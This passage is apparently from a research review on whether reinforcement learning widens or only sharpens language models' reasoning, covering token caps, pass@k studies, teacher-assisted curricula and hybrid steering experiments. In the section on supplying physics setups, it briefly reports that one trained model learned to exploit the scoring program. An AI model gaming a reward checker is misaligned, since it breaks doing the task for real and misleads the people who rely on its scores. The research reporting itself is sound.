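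More tokens did not always help the starting models solve these problems. With 64,000 tokens, they solved 37 of the 84 problems that the trained models had got right in the group with tight caps, and only 6 of 72 in the other group. The limit of 2.1 points therefore depends on a definition that tends to give a low figure. In support of that definition, the starting models' own attempts contained the decisive step on 56 of the 57 such problems where readers could identify one.

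The two models with the most reach on harder physics, QuestA and KnowRL, had both received help during training. QuestA's training prompts included part of a reference solution, and most of KnowRL's included hints. On 671 physics problems, most of them harder than the main set, their reach was 1.8 and 1.5 points. Together they had 19 new successes that they repeated in at least half of their attempts, and 13 of these held up when a language model read the answers. But KnowRL trained on QuestA's problems, so the choice of problems could explain these results just as well as the help.

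Yang also checked a small sample of the models' attempts by hand. In 50 randomly chosen pairs of attempts and a later follow-up, Yang confirmed 11 steps that a trained model had used and the failed attempt lacked, nine of which appeared in the starting model's other attempts. Yang also confirmed ten steps that only the starting model's attempt had, six of which appeared in the trained model's other attempts.

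### A controlled run with one model

The released models differ in data, training method and training length, so comparing them cannot show why some gained more reliability than others. Yang also trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, on physics problems for 60 updates with a cap of 12,000 tokens.

On 87 hard problems kept out of training, the model's score rose from 16% to 26%, almost entirely because it finished more of its attempts. The share of attempts that finished rose from 39% to 69%, while the share of finished attempts that were right stayed at 38%. Accuracy also did not change on the 49 problems that had finished attempts both before and after training.

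Yang explains this by arguing that finishing earns reward on every question, so updates from different questions all push the model toward finishing. What makes an answer correct varies from problem to problem, so what the model learns about correctness accumulates only when it trains on the same problem again. Early in training, whether an attempt finished explained 48% of the variation in reward within a group. Consistent with this explanation, a further experiment found that training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the model's success on them from 10% to 28%, but the model did no better on 293 other hard problems or on the 87 kept out of training.

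Yang also tried to supply knowledge that the model seemed to lack. Wrong physics answers often began with a wrong setup, such as a mistaken choice of which effects matter, so Yang tested five ways of providing the setup during training. Using a teacher's worked solutions raised the share of affected training problems the model solved from 12% to 59%. But on problems kept out of training, this version scored five points below ordinary reinforcement learning. A version with hints in the prompt scored one point above, which could be chance, and two others did no better. In the fifth, the model learned to exploit the scoring program, so its result was not usable.

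The cap seems to affect what a model learns. With a cap of 16,000 tokens instead of 12,000, the model improved less at finishing, and its matched reliability rose by 3.5 points. This was a single run that stopped after 40 updates, but its result agrees with the pattern across the released models. The whole experiment was also small. ProRL v2, which accounts for two of the five new successes that remained after checking, trained for 3,000 steps, fifty times as long.

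### Comparing two runs after equal reasoning

Yang's split counts an unfinished attempt as wrong, whatever it contains. Carlon and colleagues instead asked what answer the model would give if it had to stop during an unfinished attempt. They studied gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI with trained effort settings.

The user chooses low, medium (the default) or high effort, and a line in the system message passes the choice to the model. None of the settings specifies a length, but the model has learned to reason for longer at the higher ones. The setting also changes how the reasoning begins. A simple text classifier could identify the setting from the first 64 tokens of a trace with 70% accuracy. The smaller model's low-effort traces opened with more digits and mathematical symbols and mentioned fewer alternative approaches.

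For each question, Carlon and colleagues ran the model at two settings and compared the runs after the same number of reasoning tokens. If a run was still going, they ended its reasoning there and took the answer option the model gave the highest probability. If a run had already finished, they used its completed reasoning. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with three pairs of runs per question.

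The first comparison was at the point where the lower-effort run ended on its own. Low and medium effort were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high effort there. This comparison favors lower effort, because the lower-effort run has finished while the high-effort run is usually cut off partway through.

A fixed stop at 512 tokens gives a fairer comparison, and it allowed Carlon and colleagues to sort the pairs by which run had finished. This table shows how many points each kind of pair contributed to the advantage of low over high effort:

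| Model and test | Total advantage | Only low effort had finished | Neither had finished | Both had finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond | +10.6 | +11.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MMLU-Pro | +4.6 | +6.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | +19.0 | +15.8 | +3.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro | +7.7 | +7.4 | +0.4 | −0.1 |

Most of low effort's advantage came from pairs in which it had finished and high effort had not. Medium effort showed the same pattern with smaller totals. When neither run had finished, the differences were small, went in both directions, and were not clearly different from zero. Low effort therefore does well at 512 tokens mainly because it has already reached an answer, with little sign that its unfinished reasoning is better.

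Stopping early lowers accuracy when there is time to continue. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-20b was right 55.9% of the time after completing its reasoning at low effort and 64.9% at medium effort. High effort can be more accurate still if the model finishes reasoning.

The model is less accurate when its run is interrupted, but it is also less confident in its wrong answers. When a completed low- or medium-effort run was wrong, the model almost always gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000. When a high-effort run interrupted at the same point was wrong, this happened at most a quarter of the time.

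### An instruction that improved unfinished reasoning

Asking a model to be brief can do more than make it finish sooner. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason very concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly. They tested this on the 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight pairs of runs per question.

At 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Carlon and colleagues also measured accuracy with the instruction removed before they asked for the answer, so any difference must come from the reasoning already written. Measured this way, accuracy rose by 3.1 points overall. It rose by 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0) among the 2,476 pairs in which neither run had finished, and these pairs supplied 1.7 points of the overall gain. With gpt-oss, none of the differences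 between unfinished runs was clearly different from zero.

Stating a token limit in the prompt had less effect. It shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 12% to 17% but did not consistently improve accuracy at the same stopping point. The size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace was 3,741 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384.

The concise instruction also helped less as the token budget grew. In a separate comparison on MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points at 512 tokens and 1.0 at 2,048, then lowered it by 2.1 points at 8,192 and 2.7 at 16,384. The records for this comparison are less complete than for the main experiment, but this pattern is what one would expect if the model fits its answer into the budget by leaving out useful work.

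These experiments show that a shorter trace can come from stopping earlier, reasoning differently along the way, or both, and that running two versions to the same length can distinguish these causes. Because the experiments compare settings and prompts on models that had finished training, they do not show what preference or reinforcement training does to a starting model.

### Finishing as a skill

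Yang notes that finishing cannot be fully separated from knowledge, because committing to the right approach is itself a skill. The run with 64,000 tokens shows that the starting models could already solve most of the problems behind the finishing gain, but solving them in a fraction of the tokens may still take extra ability.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes a setting where this skill is easy to see. The model works through several problems in order under one shared token budget, and any problem it does not reach scores zero. Suppose another check would raise the chance of solving the current problem by 10 percentage points but use up the tokens for a later problem that the model has a 60% chance of solving. The check would lower the expected number of right answers by 0.5. If the tokens would otherwise go unused, the same check would raise it by 0.1. To do well, the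 model has to judge when more work is worth the tokens, which it can't do by always writing less.

Shorter training budgets do not reliably teach that judgment. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty on reasoning beyond 2,048 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on examples where the model's traces had been under 512 tokens before reinforcement learning, but fell by 5.9 points where they had been between 2,048 and 4,095 tokens. Without the length penalty, accuracy on a set of paired decisions rose to 61.7%, even though about a third of the traces did not finish within 4,096 tokens.

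A larger finishing term can therefore mean that the model dropped needless checks, found answers faster or gave up useful work to meet the limit. In Yang's 8-billion-parameter model, the drop in words such as "wait" suggests fewer needless checks. A more direct test is to interrupt the starting model at the length where the trained model stops. If the starting model already has the right answer, training may have taught only the decision to stop; if not, the trained model found the answer sooner. Lorup's experiment with Concise-9B, described earlier, came close to this test and found some cases of each kind.

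## Whether reinforcement learning widens the set of problems a model can solve

Yang found that released models trained with reinforcement learning rarely solved problems that their starting models always failed, but most of that evidence comes from eight attempts per problem. Other researchers have let models try each problem hundreds or thousands of times, and they disagree about whether training adds abilities, removes them, or does both.

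### The reasoning behind the test

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include at least one success 92% of the time. When a starting model finds the answer somewhere in those 256 attempts, training only had to make a rare success common (sharpening) rather than create the ability.

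Suppose a test has 100 problems. The starting model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any attempt, and it never solves the other 20. After training, the model has a 60% chance on each of 60 of those 80 problems, and it never solves the other 40 on the test.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 36% |
| 8 | 27% | 60% |
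| 32 | 65% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate as the starting model on one attempt, but the two are level at about 28 attempts, and beyond that the starting model solves more problems. If training had added abilities without removing any, the trained model would stay ahead at any number of attempts.

A test of whether a model can solve a problem has to use a realistic number of attempts. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution by chance.

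### Yue and colleagues' result

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on several model families. For mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained with GRPO. The starting models had only been pretrained, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each attempt could run to 16,384 tokens. The largest k was 128 on most of the bigger benchmarks and 1,024 on small ones such as the 2024 AIME.

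The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics with images. One of the programming models was already a reasoning model before this training, so the result is not limited to models that had only been pretrained.

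Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

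On new problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Five other reinforcement learning methods gave similar results, with pass@256 on new problems between 67.0% and 69.7%.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its starting model solved 23, including all 19 of those. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its starting model at every k, so the test can detect new abilities when training adds them.

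Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the trained models' reasoning paths were all present in the starting models. Their evidence for this is thinner, because two models can solve the same problem in different ways. They did show that a starting model assigned high probability to a trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

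A model can also reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the answer within 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, there were 25 problems that the starting model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. On the AIME, after removing problems that a model could guess without reasoning, they found sound solutions to five of the six hard problems they could judge. They also point to programming, where guessed code is very unlikely to pass every test.

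Such judgments are hard to make. One solution they print as an example of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each trace several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, which was only pretrained, with a version trained by the DAPO method. On ordinary pass@k, the starting model again caught up with the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K,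 the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

The gap was small or absent on the other three benchmarks. The starting model quickly found sound solutions on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers. The AIME result also depends on the judge, which accepted only solutions with complete and accurate reasoning. It may therefore have rejected some terse but valid solutions by the starting model. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand. They tested only one pair of models.

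They also explain how rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason soundly and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the flawed ones. The average score is 0.6, so in a large group GRPO gives sound attempts an average advantage of 0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. Training therefore favors sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This is still sharpening, because it makes sound reasoning that the model already produces more common. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those right answers still had flawed reasoning.

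### Longer training

Many of the models in these comparisons were trained only on mathematics and for a limited time. *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that longer training on more varied tasks can enable models to solve new problems. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model started from a reasoning model and was trained with a version of GRPO designed to keep its attempts varied, partly by periodically resetting the reference model.

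Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of ProRL's authors, tested that claim problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash*. They made thousands of attempts at most problems and counted those that only the starting model or only the trained model ever solved. Of 3,404 problems, the second version of ProRL gained 48 and lost 175. The first version gained 36 and lost 163. The six other trained models also lost more problems than they gained, although for some the difference was small.

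ProRL's claim holds on some tasks. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. On a pattern puzzle, a planning task and a graph-coloring task with 20 points, the first version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Other large improvements were sharpening. On one graph-coloring task, ProRL's single-attempt accuracy was 96% and its starting model's was 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL led its starting model 28% to 4% on one attempt but trailed it 30% to 40% at 1,024 attempts.

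A model can lose solutions without its text becoming more predictable. In some of the trained models, Wu and colleagues found more uncertainty about the next token but less variety in the final answers. Varied wording is therefore poor evidence that a model is still exploring different solutions.

### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Suqin Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026). Across three benchmarks, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at 265 problems and solved 711 others at least once. After training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

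Some of these changes must be luck. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same and it succeeds only once across two batches of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. If it succeeds five times, the chance that all five fall in the later batch is only 3%. Three of the 38 gains had at least five successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the study gives much firmer evidence of losses than of gains.

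One plausible cause of the losses is that more training can make the model favor a few familiar solutions even when it can't raise the score. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100% on that problem. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains why problems the model rarely solves are the most vulnerable. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and give GRPO nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other questions changes the model, which may lose the rare solution before GRPO rewards it.

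Much of this loss seems avoidable. When Suqin Yuan and colleagues increased training from 5 to 20 passes through the data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tried training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO assigns zero advantage when every attempt fails, so they used a method that still makes the wrong attempts less likely. The trained model's pass@256 then exceeded the starting model's on harder benchmarks.

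Their full method concentrates on problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves at least half the time. It raised pass@1 by 8.6 to 12.7 points on the three larger benchmarks and left pass@256 within 0.4 points of the starting model's. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose by 10 points, a difference of only three problems. These results are stronger evidence that training can preserve the set of problems a model can solve than that it can widen that set much.

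### Starting models that had already seen solutions

Reinforcement learning may add little when earlier training has already shown the model how to solve the same questions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with GRPO, and others with SFT on written solutions and then GRPO on the same questions.

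Direct GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. For a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early copies failed to improve. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 substantially, and GRPO then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already exposed the model to the solutions, so GRPO only refined them.

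After about 10 billion tokens of pretraining, the two routes ended at similar levels of pass@32. GRPO may therefore seem to widen or narrow a model's abilities depending on how much of the gain an earlier training stage has already produced. Earlier SFT cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because their mathematics models had no separate SFT stage, although the pretraining text may have included solutions.

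A rise in pass@32 is also weak evidence of a new ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.5% to 5%, pass@32 rises from 15% to 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

### Experiments with known starting skills

Researchers usually can't tell what a model learned in pretraining, so controlled studies teach a model simple operations and test whether it learns to combine them through reinforcement learning. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and reported that models learn new skills by composing old ones. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that this work began with a large pretrained model, which may already have known how to compose skills.

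Abdulsalam and colleagues instead trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Pretraining examples applied these rules one at a time. During GRPO, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depended on the right final letter and a readable format, but not on whether each step was valid.

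The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine several rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a" without going through "bc". Early in GRPO, the model mostly used single rules, and shortcuts outnumbered them only after about 12,500 iterations.

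SFT on the model's own successful attempts improved faster than GRPO at first but then leveled off. SFT copied every step in a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures. Shortcuts emerged reliably only when the pretraining data contained enough reductions in unbroken sequences. The same number scattered through the data did not have the same effect.

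The result also held for Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. After GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for that method, with 16 attempts at each, while the SFT model rarely solved any with 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, the GRPO model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required.

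This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures a model did not have in practice. But the starting models failed because their method was too long for the token limit, and they might have solved the same problems with more tokens. Under Yang's definition, which requires the starting model to finish every attempt, these successes might not count as widening the set of problems a model can solve. The trained model finishes sooner because it has found a better way to reason, so it can be both skipping unneeded thinking and reasoning better.

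### Brief help from a teacher

When every attempt at a problem fails, outside help can provide the first success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeated three steps for three rounds:

1. Make 256 attempts at each training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
2. Choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256. Have a teacher model write solutions, and train on them with SFT.
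3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes some the model can already solve, so that groups contain successes to learn from.

They tested five models on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME. The new training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. They counted 538 cases in which a starting model failed every attempt, and the models given the new training solved 226 of them. Their totals imply that these models failed on only 38 problems the starting models had solved. The count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looks too high, since its benchmark scores imply 53. Without that model, the new training solved 173 of 452.

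Part of the gain probably came from the models finishing more of their attempts. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, started with a pass@1 of 20.3% on MATH-500 and zero on both AIMEs, far below its usual level, which suggests that a tight token limit cut off many attempts. Teacher examples may also have taught the models to present answers in a form the checker accepts. Suqin Yuan and colleagues found that starting models scored higher when the checker accepted any boxed answer in the response. The main comparison also does not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of GRPO, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a teacher can add abilities.

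### What pass@k can and cannot show

If any of a starting model's attempts contains a sound solution, training did not have to create the ability to solve that problem, but the starting model may still have been of little use for solving it. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts rarely helps someone who asks for one answer, and someone who asks 500 times still needs a way to recognize the right one. Raising the success rate from 0.2% to 60% is therefore a large practical improvement in reasoning, even if pass@1,024 hardly changes.

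Failing to solve a problem is weaker evidence of what a model can do than solving it. A model that fails 256 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit, and 1,024 failures allow a rate of up to 0.3%. A tight token cap can also make a solvable problem look impossible. An unchanged pass@k doesn't show that the model still solves the same problems, because it may have gained as many as it lost.

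Narrowing is most likely when a model trains mainly on problems it can already solve and training continues long after pass@1 has leveled off. It has appeared in models that were only pretrained and in reasoning models, mostly in mathematics and at large k. Widening is most likely when the model knows the basic steps but has not learned to combine them, as in the grammar and circuit experiments, or when training includes problems it usually fails. For problems it never solves, the model needs help from a teacher, a different training signal or progress on related problems. Most of these studies used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none used more than 32 billion, so they do not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to larger models.

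## Experiments that put the trained model's decisions into the untrained one

Pass@k shows whether a starting model can ever solve a problem, but not what it lacks when it fails. To find out, researchers have let the starting model write a response while the trained model makes only some of the decisions. If a few of the trained model's decisions are enough to recover most of the accuracy that training added, the starting model must already have been able to make the rest.

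The usual measure is a recovery rate:

recovery = (hybrid's accuracy − starting model's accuracy) / (trained model's accuracy − starting model's accuracy)

If training raised accuracy from 40% to 80% and the hybrid scores 70%, the hybrid recovers 75% of the gain. How to interpret that figure depends on what the decisions taken from the trained model contain. A decision to check a result only determines what the starting model does next, but a number copied from the trained model could be part of the solution.

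### Finding behaviors and inducing them

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built hybrids from nine pairs of models, each made up of a model that had only been pretrained and a version trained further. Four of the trained models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Another four learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces through SFT, and QwQ-32B went through SFT and then reinforcement learning.

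Venhoff and colleagues began by looking for reasoning behaviors in each trained model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token:

1. Collect the trained model's traces on about 12,000 questions from many subjects, and split them into sentences.
2. Average the activations over each sentence.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to describe each sentence using at most three categories from a short list. The network works out the categories itself. The lists in the main experiments had between 5 and 15.
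4. Give another language model example sentences from each category and ask it to name what they have in common.

The resulting names include "Problem Decomposition", "Arithmetic Computation" and "Metacognitive Self-Prompts". As a check, a person labeled one model's 15 categories without seeing these names, and 14 of the labels matched them fully or partly.

Venhoff and colleagues then tried to make the starting model show the same behaviors. For each category, they trained a vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the starting model's activations a little over a third of the way through its layers. They ran the starting model on the trained model's responses and marked every position where its most likely next token differed from the one the trained model had written. They used the trained model's activations at each marked position to assign it a category, then adjusted that category's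 vector so that adding it made the trained model's token more likely. A small network set how strongly to add the vector, based on the starting model's activations.

At each token, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If both models have the same most likely next token, the hybrid writes it. Otherwise, the trained model's activations select a category, the researchers' program adds that category's vector to the starting model, and the starting model picks the token. In the hybrids for reinforcement-trained models, this steering affected 5% to 12% of tokens.

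### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

These are some of the results on MATH-500:

| Trained model | Training | Starting model | Hybrid | Trained model's accuracy | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
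| R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | SFT | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On average across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 11% of the gain from distillation. The second figure seems to include QwQ-32B, because the hybrids for the four purely distilled models recovered only about 8% on average. The three 32-billion-parameter models give the clearest comparison, since they share a starting model and end with similar scores.

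Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviors it already has, while distillation also teaches new ones. That fits the earlier evidence that SFT passes on a teacher's habits. But they acknowledge that their vectors may simply be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

Results also varied widely around the 76% average. On MATH-500 and a second set of problems from the same source, the hybrids for the two larger reinforcement-trained models recovered only about half the gain. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because Venhoff and colleagues told the trained models to reason step by step but gave the starting models and hybrids only a plain instruction to answer the question.

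The distilled models may have been allowed more tokens than the paper reports. It gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for every model, yet the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 93.4% on MATH-500. The larger model from the same series that Arora and Zanette tested averaged about 4,000 tokens per response at a similar score. If the distilled models had a higher limit than their hybrids, the 11% understates what the vectors can recover. The vectors were also trained on only the first 2,048 tokens of each response, so they may not capture behaviors that appear later in long traces.

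"When" in the paper's title refers to when to use a behavior, such as checking a result or breaking a problem into parts, not when to stop thinking. Venhoff and colleagues did not test whether the hybrids stopped at better moments, so their result does not support the view that training teaches a model to skip unneeded thinking. Their closest evidence about stopping is a category called "Answer Declarations", which accounted for about 30% of the steering in the smallest reinforcement-trained pair. In the two largest pairs, the most common categories were ordinary steps such as calculating and listing the given data.

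One problem from MATH-500 shows how the steering can help. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| under a condition on the curve ax² + bx + c. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the right answer, 17. Without steering, the starting model got the problem wrong.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

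In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens chosen by the trained model into the untrained model's responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, using GRPO with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The hybrid runs both models on the same text and compares their most likely next tokens. If these differ, it writes the trained model's token. Otherwise it samples from the starting model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

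A borrowed token affects the rest of the response, because the starting model continues from it. With borrowed tokens, the starting model's average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. In this case, reinforcement learning made the model more accurate and its responses much longer, and the borrowed tokens had both effects on the starting model.

Finishing more responses can explain only a small part of the improvement. The starting model gave no final answer in about 12% of its AIME responses. If it had finished all of those and been right as often as in the rest, its pass@1 would have risen by about 1.4 points, whereas training raised it by 9.3.

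### "Alright" and "Wait"

The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", while the starting model's openings varied. All 1,920 of the hybrid's responses also began with "Alright". Zhang and colleagues therefore tested supplying only that word and letting the starting model write the rest. They also tested a version that opened with "Alright" and then used the starting model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed.

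| What wrote the response | Pass@1 | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting model after "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with its own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Hybrid with the trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The opening word, "Alright", recovered 35% of the gain by itself. A likely reason is that it often begins worked reasoning in the text the model learned from, so the word prompts the model to continue in that style. The exact share is uncertain because the starting model's score varied by about 2 points between runs, and a longer opening, "Alright, I", raised pass@1 by only 1.6 points.

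The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the starting model. The gain might therefore come from more checking, so Zhang and colleagues tried adding the word to the starting model's responses by fixed rules. Inserting "Wait" whenever the model began a section heading straight after a formula lowered pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%. Inserting it whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens lowered pass@1 to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong. Using "Wait" as often as the trained model does therefore doesn't help if the word comes at the wrong moments.

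To see what the useful replacements looked like, Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses by the hybrid to 19 problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. These contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text:

| Kind of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary content words | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
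| Opening and pause words, such as "Alright" and "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Headings, punctuation and other changes | 4.4% |

Three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and very few were conspicuous pause words. These counts do not show which replacements mattered. Most of the roughly 240 in each response may have made no difference, and a single one could have kept the solution from going wrong. In one response, the starting model added two totals to get 809 and was about to move on. The trained model supplied "Wait", and the starting model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

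### More problems solved in 256 attempts

The hybrid also bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning widens or narrows the set of problems a model can solve. In a separate run with more attempts at the same 120 problems, Zhang and colleagues found:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
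| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The starting model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the hybrid solved more problems than either. It led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the starting model by about as much, though the second interval just includes zero. A larger pair, based on Qwen3-8B, showed the same order, with the hybrid at 72.5%, the starting model at 68.3% and the trained model at 66.8%.

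Mixing whole responses from the two models does not have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues took 92% of responses from the trained model and 8% from the starting model, pass@1 was the same as the hybrid's, but pass@256 was only 61.5%.

The hybrid's attempts were more varied than the trained model's. Among 16 responses to a problem, it produced an average of 9.7 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the starting model. This variety may explain why the hybrid solved more problems, although Zhang and colleagues did not establish this. At least in these tests, the hybrid could use the trained model's useful choices without losing as much variety. The comparison favors the hybrid in one respect, because it runs both models for every token and so uses more computation per attempt.

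### Timing or knowledge?

Both kinds of hybrid consult the trained model throughout the response, so the trained model may supply knowledge as well as timing. If a teacher reads over a student's shoulder and corrects one word in 25, a right answer doesn't show that the student already knew everything except when to act.

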